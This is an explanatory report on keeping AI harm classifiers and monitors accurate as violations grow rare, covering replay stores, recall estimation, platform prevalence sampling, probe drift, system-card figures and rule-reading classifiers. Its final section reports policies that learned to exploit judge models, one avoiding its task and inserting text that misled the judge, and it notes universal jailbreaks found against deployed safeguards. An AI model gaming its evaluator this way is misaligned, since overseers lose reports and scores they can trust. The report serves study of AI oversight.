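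Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor only works if the current agent fails in ways that resemble its predecessors' failures. They left out data from the start of training, when the agents failed very often, and this may have made the resemblance closer. The Road Runner agent from the Atari experiments shows how the assumption can fail, since a predictor trained on its early deaths might not have flagged the corner where it later waited for the coyote.

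The same approach might help to find prompts that a language model still handles badly. In the Safe RLHF experiment, labeling the original policy's answers would reveal far more failures per label than labeling the final policy's. But the earlier failures might be less relevant, because some later ones mixed a refusal with harmful advice. A person or a classifier would also have to judge each new answer, whereas the humanoid test needed no harm classifier because the simulator could detect a fall from the height of the head.

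### Keeping data from every round

A team that retrains a reward model over several rounds can use all the data collected so far, a sample from every round, or only the latest data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard procedure that keeps everything, adding each new comparison to a growing dataset and training the reward model on all of it.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared the three options over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model, standing in for human judges, chose the better one. A reward model about a hundredth of the size learned from these choices and then guided the policy's training. By the fourth round, the options looked like this:

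| Option | Comparisons used | From earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Sample equally from every round | 1,000 | 750 |
| Use only the latest round | 1,000 | 0 |

After one round, the policy's true score collapsed and became negative once its KL divergence from the initial policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, keeping all the data, sampling from it, and using only the latest data all prevented this collapse. Keeping everything gave the best scores, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200, and sampling did slightly better than using only the latest data.

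The reward model trained on all the stored data also had four times as many examples, and the researchers attribute its advantage to the larger dataset. The result therefore doesn't prove that old data has special value. Sampling and using only the latest round involve the same amount of data, so comparing those two is a fairer test of old examples against new ones. The benefit in that comparison was small. The experiment also provides little evidence about forgetting, because each reward model started from the same initial network, not from the previous round's reward model, and so had nothing from earlier rounds to forget.

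Old data may matter more for a harm classifier than for the reward model in this experiment. Every comparison had a better and a worse answer, so the reward model always had examples of both. A team that kept only the latest answers from a policy that had become safe would discard nearly all its examples of violations. Still, pooling the data from all three rounds did not clearly improve the accuracy of the Safe RLHF cost model.

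A team can also keep its old reward models and combine their scores. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores from every round did no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest one both came close to the results of keeping all the data. For cost models, the cautious equivalent would be to take the highest cost, so that an answer counts as harmful if any version of the cost model rated it harmful. This would preserve the ability to detect older kinds of harm without the old examples, but the team would have to run every version, and one version's mistake would be enough to penalise a harmless answer.

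### Which failures to keep

A team with a fixed-size store needs a rule for what to keep. Reservoir sampling, a common rule, keeps a uniform random sample of everything that has arrived so far. Once a store of $K$ items is full, the $n$th item to arrive enters with probability $K/n$ and replaces a stored item chosen at random. Araujo, Balabin and colleagues (2022) found in *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?* that uniform random samples work well for text classifiers, especially when the store is small.

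Following that advice could leave rare violations out of the store. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 about nerve agents. A uniform sample of 1,000 exchanges would contain 0.1 of them on average, so it would probably contain none. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a comparison of methods for classifying radar signals, describes an alternative that gives each task an equal share of the store. If a team gave equal shares to the 14 categories of harm in Safe RLHF, each category would get about 71 of the 1,000 places.

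Equal quotas become less useful as the number of categories grows. The abusive-text study divided 500 places among five subjects, giving each 100. With 50 kinds of harm, each would get only ten. Some kinds also need more examples than others. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) found that the right size for a store depends on task difficulty, the number of classes and the amount of data. Extra places helped most when the store was small. Threats that all use similar wording may need few places, while fraud, which can look like almost any ordinary message, may need many.

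For text, a team can often avoid the problem by keeping every violation. Violations are rare enough to make this practical, just as catastrophes were rare enough for Lipton and colleagues to keep them all. Even 100,000 violations of 1,000 words each would take up less than a gigabyte. The team can then apply quotas when it draws training batches, and change them later without having lost any examples. Quotas don't guarantee balance, though. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey of such methods, warns that a model trained with replay can still favour newer classes over older ones, and describes a correction that rescales the model's outputs.

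The store should also include harmless examples from every round. As a policy becomes safer, it produces few new violations, so most of those in the training data come from older versions. If the harmless examples are all recent, a classifier can separate the two groups by writing style. It might learn that short, clumsy answers are harmful because an early version of the policy wrote that way, and then pass a fluent answer that contains the same instructions. Harmless answers from the early version would make this shortcut unreliable. The safe store in intrinsic fear provides this contrast because its states come from the same games as the danger states.

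### When a stored label becomes wrong

A stored example keeps its old label after the content rules change. Suppose a company used to block questions about growing common bacteria and now allows them. Its store has 200 such questions labelled as violations, and the first week under the new rules adds 20 labelled harmless. If the classifier trains on all 220, it will probably keep blocking the questions, because the old labels outnumber the new ones by ten to one. Replaying stored examples more often makes this worse, because it gives the outdated labels more weight.

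The team can prevent this by recording which rule each example broke. When a rule changes, reviewers then need to check only the examples filed under it, in this case 200 items instead of the whole store. If a rule becomes stricter, they also have to check the harmless examples, since some may now be violations. Near misses are the obvious place to start, because they were close to the old boundary.

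A team that keeps the original text can relabel it. *Continual Learning* (2020), a thesis on replay, points out that raw examples are also easy to control, because the team can delete them or stop replaying them. Old judgements are harder to remove from methods that preserve a model's behaviour directly. For example, ContiGuard trains each new version to represent stored examples nearly as the previous version did. This helps prevent forgetting, but if the rules change, it could also help preserve a judgement the team no longer wants.

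### Material that a team can't keep

Some violations are too sensitive or dangerous to store. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, with narrow exceptions, so most companies can't collect them for training. Working instructions for making weapons may be legal to store, but a leak would be very dangerous. Conversations with users raise privacy problems because they may contain medical details or other people's names, and a user may have the right to have them deleted. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* cites privacy as one reason for working with a small store instead of the full data.

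Removing names, as OpenAI did before labelling its traffic, doesn't fully protect privacy, because the rest of a message can still identify someone. Deleting a stored example also doesn't undo its effect on a classifier already trained on it. To remove that effect, a team may need to retrain from an earlier version.

A generator that imitates old examples can sometimes replace them. This suits ordinary abuse better than the most serious harms. A generator trained on private messages may repeat parts of them, and one that can write convincing weapons instructions needs as much protection as the collection it replaces. Imitations of child sexual abuse images are also illegal in many countries, so replacing the images with a generator doesn't remove the legal problem.

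## How can anyone tell whether the classifier still works?

To tell whether a harm classifier still works, a team needs to estimate its recall, the share of violations it catches. When the classifier flags less each month, the policy may have become safer or the classifier may have started to miss more. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because if one output in 10,000 is a violation, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate.

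Some published figures sound like recall but leave out the violations that nobody found. Facebook (2021) reported a "proactive rate" of more than 97% for hate speech. This is the share of posts it acted on that its own systems found before a user reported them. Suppose there are 1,000 hateful posts, and the systems find 97 while users report three more. The proactive rate is 97%, but 900 posts are still up and recall is below 10%. Facebook acknowledged that the rate doesn't show what the company is missing, and treated prevalence as its most important measure instead.

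### What a clean random sample proves

The most direct check is to label a random sample of outputs, whatever their scores. Often the sample will contain no violations at all, which still leaves room for some in the traffic. If a share $p$ of all outputs are violations, the chance that $n$ random outputs include none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible:

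$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ random samples contain no violations, the violation rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A sample of 3,000 with no violations puts the rate below about 0.1%, but a service that gives ten million answers a day could still produce up to 10,000 violations a day.

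Uesato and colleagues illustrate how much testing rare failures require with a carmaker for which one crash would outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it crashes less than once in that distance. By the rule of three, it would need 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident.

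### Estimating recall from two groups

A random sample limits the policy's violation rate, but recall also requires a count of the violations that the classifier caught. Suppose a policy produces 1,000,000 outputs and the classifier flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers label a sample of the flagged outputs and find that 60% are violations, so the classifier has caught about 6,000. They also label 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged outputs and find one violation. Each of those labels stands for 198 outputs, so the classifier has missed about 198 violations, and

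$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{6{,}000}{6{,}000 + 198} \approx 97\%.$$

This estimate depends heavily on the one violation found in the sample. If samples of this size contained 5.57 violations on average, there would still be a 2.5% chance of finding one or none. If they contained only 0.025 on average, there would be a 2.5% chance of finding at least one. These averages are the ends of the 95% range and correspond to about 1,100 and about five missed violations, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 84% to 99.9%. The uncertainty in the 60% matters much less, because it changes the number of caught violations by a few per cent, while the number missed could vary by a factor of 200.

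The single find could also be a reviewer's mistake, since an error rate of one in 5,000 would produce one on average.

The recall estimate gets much worse as the policy improves, even if the classifier is as good as before. Suppose the policy becomes a hundred times safer, so the classifier flags 100 of the next million outputs and 60 of them are violations. Reviewers label 5,000 of the rest and find none. By the rule of three, up to 600 violations could remain among the unflagged outputs, so recall could be anything from 9% to 100%. To show that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would have to label several hundred thousand unflagged outputs and find no violations.

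### Sampling more where the scores are higher

Reviewers learn more from the same number of labels if they sample more heavily where missed violations are likely. Suppose the classifier flags anything in the original batch that scores above 0.5. Of the 990,000 unflagged outputs, 40,000 score between 0.1 and 0.5, and 950,000 score lower. Of the 5,000 outputs the team labels, 2,000 come from the higher band and include nine violations, and 3,000 come from the lower band and include none.

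Each label in the higher band represents 20 outputs, so finding nine violations there implies about 180 missed violations, and recall is again about 97%. This estimate is much firmer because it is based on nine violations instead of one. The range for the higher band is about 82 to 342 missed violations, which puts recall between 95% and 99%. Getting a range that narrow with purely random labelling would take around 50,000 labels.

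That range assumes the low-scoring band contains no violations, but finding none in 3,000 labelled items doesn't prove that. By the rule of three, the band could contain up to 950 violations. Recall would then be about 84%, the same as the lower limit from random labelling. So the narrower range depends on trusting the classifier's scores, which are least reliable in its blind spots.

The same idea works without bands. If each output $i$ has its own probability $q_i$ of being labelled, the estimated number of missed violations is

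$$\hat{M} = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{q_i},$$

where the sum covers the labelled outputs and $y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. An output with a one-in-50 chance of selection therefore counts as 50. This is called importance weighting. Uesato and colleagues used it to estimate how often trained agents fail, with a learned predictor of failure to choose the test cases. They proved that the estimate varies least when the chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the true probability of failure. A case that is 100 times as risky should be tested ten times as often, not 100 times.

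A wrong predictor doesn't bias the estimate as long as every possible failure has some chance of being sampled. But an estimate can be right on average and still be far off nearly every time. Suppose a blind spot contains 100 violations, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of entering the day's sample. On about 99 days in 100, the sample includes none of them, and the estimate for the blind spot is zero. On the remaining day it includes one, which counts as 10,000, so the daily estimates average the correct 100 even though none of them is close to it.

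A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which measures how unequal the weights are:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the weight of label $i$. With 100 labels of weight 1 and one of weight 100, the effective size is about 4, so the 101 labels are about as informative as four equally weighted ones. But the effective size doesn't reveal a blind spot from which no labels have been drawn.

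### How platforms measure prevalence

Large platforms use these methods every day to estimate the share of views that go to violating content. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube samples views, has reviewers judge the videos, and combines their decisions into a "violative view rate", which excludes spam. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google paid for, describes the sampling in more detail. A classifier scores each video, and YouTube divides views into four bands by score, plus a fifth for videos without one. Barnett tested the method on an invented population with 4,000 labels a day. The last column is calculated from the others:

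| Band | Share of views | Violation rate | Labels | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

The labels would include about 24 violations a day, compared with eight under simple random sampling. If the true rate is 0.20%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. Simple random sampling would give about 0.071, and would need about 6,800 labels to match the 0.054.

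To guard against misleading scores, YouTube also redistributes its labels each day according to the violation rates it found in each score band over the previous 90 days. If violations became more common among low-scoring videos, more labels would go there. Barnett suggests that a shorter window, such as 30 days, might suit periods of rapid change. In the invented population, labelling finds about 94 violations in the lowest band over 90 days, enough to notice a change. It would find only about one for a harm 100 times rarer, so redistributing labels would do little for a single rare category.

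Meta's *Prevalence* describes a similar method for Facebook and Instagram. Reviewers label a sample of views, and for some kinds of violation Meta samples more heavily from the parts of the service where those violations are more common. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta often finds too few very rare violations to estimate a rate, so for these it publishes only an upper limit, such as 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. A team that found no violations would need about 7,500 randomly sampled views to support that limit. The measurement covers the parts of the services that account for more than 90% of views, but not private messages on Messenger or Instagram.

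Changes in how reviewers label samples can change measured prevalence even when the content hasn't changed. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this to better training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples. If so, the earlier figure was probably too low. The published ranges didn't show this because they reflect sampling error, not labeling error.

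Pinterest already uses a language model for most of this labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that weights each item for sampling by its views and its risk score. A small constant added to the score gives every viewed item some chance of being sampled. In three policy areas, the weighting raised the share of violations among labelled items to between 6 and 11 times the share found when sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence.

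A formula can correct such figures for the labeller's errors. If the labeller has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, and it marks a share $m$ of items as violations, the true prevalence is

$$\pi = \frac{m - f}{r - f}.$$

Suppose a labeller with 90% recall marks 0.6% of items as violations. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, true prevalence is about 0.11%. If the rate is 0.4%, prevalence is about 0.22%, twice as high. Telling those two rates apart would take many thousands of expert labels. Dobi and colleagues mention correcting prevalence for labeller error, but prefer to report the uncorrected figure and monitor the labeller's error rates separately.

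None of these platforms measures recall. The share of views that go to violating content falls when the classifier improves, but it also falls when people post less of that content. The share could therefore stay steady while the classifier gets worse, if users are also posting fewer violations.

### Frozen and refreshed test sets

A labelled test set can include as many violations as a team can collect, however rare they have become in traffic. If the team never changes the set, any change in the score comes from the classifier. A frozen test set is therefore good for detecting forgetting, such as when a classifier that used to catch 95% of the old bomb recipes now catches 80%.

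A frozen set can't detect drift, because it contains only violations collected before it was frozen. In the earlier example with 100 kinds of violation, the cost model's recall on the policy's answers fell to 16%, but its recall on a frozen set with equal numbers of each kind would still be 95%.

Frozen test sets also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company replaced its older disallowed-content tests after scores neared the maximum. The new tests use conversations from real traffic, chosen because existing models didn't yet handle them well. They test the policy rather than a classifier, but a team refreshing a classifier's test set has to make the same decision about which examples to include.

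The way a team chooses test examples can make a classifier look better than it is. If a team builds a test set from 100 violations that its current classifier missed, that classifier's recall on the set is zero. A replacement that is no better overall but makes slightly different mistakes will catch some of the 100 and look like an improvement. If the team takes its examples from what the classifier flags, the set contains no misses and the measured recall is too high. A random or score-weighted sample of traffic avoids both problems, as long as the team tests a classifier on the sample before training on it.

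Scores on different test sets aren't comparable, so a team that refreshes its set should run the old and new classifiers on both versions. When Pinterest replaces the model that supplies its risk scores, it similarly estimates prevalence with both models' scores and checks that the results agree within sampling error. Pinterest also has experts periodically label fresh test sets for its language model, and sends a random subset of each day's sample to human reviewers.

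### Planted violations and second classifiers

A team can also plant labelled violations in the traffic and count how many the system catches. If it catches 285 of 300, recall on the planted items is 95%, with a range of roughly 92% to 97%. The width of that range doesn't depend on how rare real violations are. Planting also tests the rest of the system. For example, a software update could stop sending long messages to the classifier and let violations through, which a test set run separately would never show.

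Planted violations only represent the harms that someone thought to plant. If they come from the same generator as the classifier's training data, they may be easier to catch than real ones. The team also has to keep planted violations away from users and out of its prevalence figures.

A second classifier can find violations that the first one missed. If the two make independent mistakes, it can also be used to estimate the first one's recall. Suppose the second classifier catches 50 violations, all confirmed by reviewers, and the first had caught 40 of them. If those 50 are typical of all violations, the first classifier's recall is about 80%. If the first classifier caught 80 violations in total, then about 100 violations exist.

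Two classifiers rarely make independent mistakes, though. Suppose there are another 100 violations that neither can recognise. The calculation still gives 80%, but true recall is 40%. Pinterest reduces this risk by labelling content with a language model separate from its enforcement classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two separate processes, one training the policy to handle biological requests safely and the other training the classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Separately trained models can still miss the same violations if they follow the same written definition of harm.

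### Classifiers that read the policy's internal representations

Freezing a classifier protects it less if it reads the policy's internal representations, as the linear probe in Anthropic's 2026 filter does, because training the policy changes those representations.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested how much change such a classifier can tolerate. They passed 10,000 news-site comments, half of them toxic, through a language model and kept the list of numbers, called an embedding, that the model computed at the last word of each comment. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxicity from these embeddings, then altered the test comments' embeddings without changing the classifier.

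At first, the chance that the classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one was between 85% and 90%. Shifts with a magnitude below 0.01 lowered this chance by less than five percentage points, but a shift of 0.028 lowered it to 49.75%, no better than guessing. Yet average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. An alarm based on average confidence might therefore miss a complete failure.

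Confidence stays high because it depends on how far a score is from zero, in either direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability. A score of 3 corresponds to a 95% probability that the comment is toxic. If a shift in the embedding subtracts 6, the score becomes −3, and the classifier assigns a 95% probability that the same comment is harmless. Random shifts change the sign of many scores without bringing them closer to zero on average.

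The shift was larger than Sahoo and colleagues describe. They equate a magnitude of 0.02 with a turn of about 1° in the embedding's direction, but their main formula adds independent noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The combined noise has a length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the whole embedding, so it turns the embedding by roughly 31°. They also report a collapse when they moved every embedding in the same direction, which is surprising because such a move should raise or lower all the scores by about the same amount and leave their order mostly intact.

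Sahoo and colleagues simulated all of the drift rather than testing a classifier on two real versions of a model, and they list the size of real shifts as an open question. Their experiment shows that a classifier can fail completely while its confidence stays high, but not that an ordinary model update would cause this.

They also report that a safety-tuned model was about 20% harder to classify than a base model. The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the toxic and harmless embeddings separate, was 0.198 for the tuned model and 0.245 for the base model. If safety training causes this drop, it would weaken the classifier even when violations aren't scarce. But the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model 0.6 billion, so the drop could come from size or some other difference between them. A fair test would compare the same model before and after safety training.

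Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining such classifiers with every model update and testing them on labelled data, and this advice doesn't depend on the exact figures. A test on 200 labelled examples, half of them violations, would be enough to detect a classifier that has collapsed to guessing. OpenAI already trains and tunes a separate set of these classifiers for each model that uses them, because the internal patterns differ between models.

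### What recent system cards disclose

Companies usually publish a system card, a report on safety tests, when they release a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, gives recall figures for the system that monitors conversations about biology and cybersecurity:

| | Overall | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

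OpenAI's test set combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations from the company's own investigations, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't seen in traffic. Experts checked the examples. The synthetic ones serve much the same purpose as planted violations, although OpenAI ran the test offline. Because the company chose difficult cases, recall on ordinary violations may be higher than these figures, but it could be far lower on kinds of violation the test set didn't include. The card doesn't give the number of examples or a false-positive rate with the figures, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or tell how many harmless conversations the system stopped.

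The figures also suggest that the prompt and answer checks miss many of the same violations. This assumes that all three columns cover the same conversations and that "overall" counts a violation caught in either the prompt or the answer. If the two checks failed independently, they would together catch about 95% of the cybersecurity violations. The reported 80.6% is barely higher than the figure for answers alone, so on these assumptions, checking prompts caught almost nothing that checking answers had missed.

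Recall on a fixed set is also a poor measure of how well a classifier handles attackers who adapt. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Its testers had help that real attackers would lack, including access to the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules.

In the same card, OpenAI estimates how often the new model will break the content rules after release. It took past conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the final answer, and labelled the results automatically. It predicted about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, but warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

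The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes the same kind of test for the monitor and adds one by an outside organisation, SecureBio. With its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. SecureBio's test covers the policy and its filters together, so it is the right measure of what a user can obtain, but it can't show whether the classifier still works. A policy that refuses more by itself would raise the score even if the classifier had got worse.

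## Do classifiers that read written rules escape the problem?

Every remedy so far gives the classifier more examples of harm, but a general language model may not need them. Its training text already covers most kinds of harm, so a team can give it the content rules and ask whether an item breaks them. Because it doesn't learn about harm from the policy's violations, it won't forget what harm looks like when they stop. If it is accurate enough, the shortage of violations is a problem only for older classifiers that are trained on them.

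According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), an ordinary classifier never sees the written rules and has to infer them from thousands of labelled examples. The two openly available gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the rules together with the item, reason in writing and give a verdict.

Write $x$ for the item, $k$ for the text of the rules and $\phi$ for the classifier's weights. The two designs estimate different probabilities:

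$$\text{ordinary: } p_\phi(\text{violation} \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{rule-reading: } p_\phi(\text{violation} \mid k, x).$$

A rule-reading classifier keeps the rules in $k$, so the team can edit them without changing $\phi$, whereas an ordinary classifier keeps everything about the rules in $\phi$, which retraining can damage. The team still has to choose the probability at which an item counts as a violation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets this threshold on validation data, so a team that follows it needs some labelled violations.

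### One borderline message

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing the rules in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria, and a few short examples near the boundary. It includes sample rules about spam. Suppose a shop sends this invented message: "Thanks for subscribing! Our photo course is half price this week." The model would reason roughly as follows:

1. The definitions describe spam as unsolicited, repetitive, deceptive or low-value promotion. A promotion is unsolicited if the recipient neither asked for it nor has a relationship with the sender.
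2. The message promotes a course, so two rules might apply. Rule SP2.a forbids cold promotion, and rule SP0.d allows a single promotion that fits its context, such as a welcome guide for a new subscriber.
3. The recipient has subscribed, and nothing in the message is repetitive or deceptive, so SP0.d fits better.
4. The model returns "valid" and the number of the rule, which a reviewer can check.

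Now suppose the company decides that welcome messages may not advertise anything with a price. It adds a sentence to SP0.d, and the next copy of the message should get "invalid". An ordinary classifier would need relabelled examples and another training run.

The verdicts also depend on how well the rules are written. Under the sample rules, the model should lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear, but the levels are 0, 2, 3 and 4. An unclear cold promotion at level 2 would drop to level 1, which doesn't exist.

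Even clear rules may not change a model's verdict. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, for settings such as an esports chat and a shopping site. The models often failed to change their verdicts when the rules changed, especially when a rule allowed something their safety training had taught them to treat as harmful. For example, a model might flag a medical question about sex on a health forum that permits such questions. Some of the apparent failures could be labelling errors, since a committee of three language models supplied most of the answers counted as correct.

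In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to follow the rules it is given. They labelled the same texts under contradictory rules. One set might forbid subtle slights against many groups, while another forbids only violent threats against a few. A model that ignores the rules can't get both labels right. The idea is the same as pairing a violation with a near-miss harmless example, except that the rules differ instead of the text.

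### How accurate are they?

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for gpt-oss-safeguard and for Safety Reasoner, the internal tool it was developed from. Two columns use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only when both are high.

| Model | Every verdict right, several sets of rules | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
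| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column understates how often individual verdicts are right, because one wrong verdict makes the whole item count as wrong. With ten sets of rules and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each set would get every verdict right on 46% of items. OpenAI doesn't say how many sets it used.

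The extra training raised that figure from 32.5% to 46.3% for the larger model. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements. Rule-reading classifiers can therefore depend on labelled examples too, although they learn from them how to apply rules in general.

The table contains no ordinary classifiers, but OpenAI says that those trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. OpenAI also continues to build them. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for one that detects child sexual abuse images, which gpt-oss-safeguard can't do because it handles only text.

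Outside comparisons are more favourable to classifiers that read the rules, but they rarely include a classifier trained on many labels for the same rules. On Chakrabarti and colleagues' own hate-speech test, CoPE had an F1 of 91%, against 80% for ShieldGemma and 74% for Llama Guard 3, which were built around fixed lists of harms. On Ethos, a public dataset, CoPE scored 84%, ShieldGemma 82% and Llama Guard 3 83%. CoPE's large lead on the first test may therefore have come partly from that test's labels being produced in the same way as its training labels. Two of CoPE's creators work for Zentropi, the company behind it.

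Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5, given Bluesky's rules, had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system, which combines automated labels with human moderators. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts in this sample but caught only 12% of the violations. Detailed criteria and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

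Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier trained on a different set of rules, had an F1 of 0.14 on the same random posts. Giving it Bluesky's rules raised this to 0.24, but Llama 4, the general model it was built from, reached 0.44. Training on one set of rules seems to have made the model worse at following another. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's point, because Llama Guard 4 hadn't trained on tens of thousands of labels for Bluesky's rules.

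### Cost and delay

Reading the rules for every item takes a lot of computation and money. OpenAI says safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches. Majumdar and colleagues spent between $26 and $49 to label their 4,000 posts with Gemini 3.5, depending on how much of the rulebook they included. At the higher price, labeling the 1.14 billion posts they collected from Bluesky over ten months would cost about $14 million.

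Much of the delay comes from writing out the reasoning. In *RealGuard* (2026), a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters took 792 milliseconds per decision when it reasoned in words. A classifier of the same size that reasoned internally took 57 milliseconds and had a slightly higher F1 on users' requests (82.8% compared with 81.0%). *Jev-Guard* (2026), a fast classifier that works from editable rules, was 93.7% accurate on about 7,000 examples. A fine-tuned model that generates text was 93.4% accurate and took nearly nine times as long. Small classifiers can also perform nearly as well as much larger ones. *GLiGuard* (2026), with 0.3 billion parameters, was within 1.7 F1 points of the best result for harmful prompts. Its longest delay was 73 milliseconds, compared with 486 milliseconds for a model with 8 billion parameters.

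*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that accept written rules but return only a choice or a score. Adding the five most similar past decisions to the prompt generally helped Jev. With Laya, it often changed how many items the model flagged without making it better at telling violations from harmless posts. Past decisions also have some of the same problems as a replay store, because they can be out of date and there may be none for a new harm.

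OpenAI saves computation in areas such as biology and self-harm by first running small classifiers with high recall and having Safety Reasoner review only what they select. Safety Reasoner therefore never reviews the violations they miss. If the small classifiers select 90% of violations and Safety Reasoner catches 95% of those, the system's recall is 85.5%. The small classifiers are also ordinary trained ones, so the first stage still has the original problem.

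### Which of the four problems remain

Classifiers that read written rules largely avoid forgetting. A team can change the rules without retraining the model, so a lack of recent violations doesn't degrade the model. Retraining the model to apply rules better could still cause forgetting, as could replacing it with a newer version that handles some harms worse.

If nobody retrains the classifier, one-sided labels can't distort its weights, but they can still distort its written rules. If the people who edit the rules see only flagged items, they will add exceptions for false alarms, but they won't see the missed violations that would give them a reason to make the rules stricter. After enough edits, the rules could become too permissive even if each exception was sensible.

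Precision still falls as violations become rarer. Among the random Bluesky posts, 2.7% were violations. Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of the harmless posts, but its precision was 55%. If violations became ten times rarer and nothing else changed, its precision would drop to about 11%. Among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 83.7% were violations, and the same model's precision was 88% even though it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the harmless ones.

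Recall is just as hard to check. Majumdar and colleagues had two people label each of the 1,000 random posts, which contained about 27 violations. Gemini 3.5's measured recall was 67%, but with so few violations the true figure could be from roughly 46% to 84%. When a rule is edited, running the new wording on old traffic shows which verdicts change, but someone still has to decide whether the changes are right.

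People sometimes can't agree on which verdict is right under written rules. When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 reached different verdicts under the same Bluesky rules, two of the researchers judged which model was right, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.27).

### Training a policy against a rule-reading judge

A policy can drift towards the errors of a judge that reads instructions, just as it can with an ordinary cost model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using judges of general answer quality. They used a large language model as the gold standard, trained smaller judges on its ratings, and then trained policies to earn high scores from those smaller judges.

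When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, every policy eventually learned to exploit them. The policies' scores from their own judges rose while their scores from the gold standard fell. Larger judges delayed this, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented it. Giving a judge written criteria for each request raised its agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but policies still learned to exploit it.

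Policies trained against judges that reasoned first also scored well with the gold standard, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy had learned to avoid the task and add text that misled the judge. The same trick fooled the gold standard and, on a public benchmark, another language model acting as judge. It still worked after the researchers rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to rule it out. The main advantage of a classifier that reads written rules is that people can edit them, and in this case editing them didn't correct the error.

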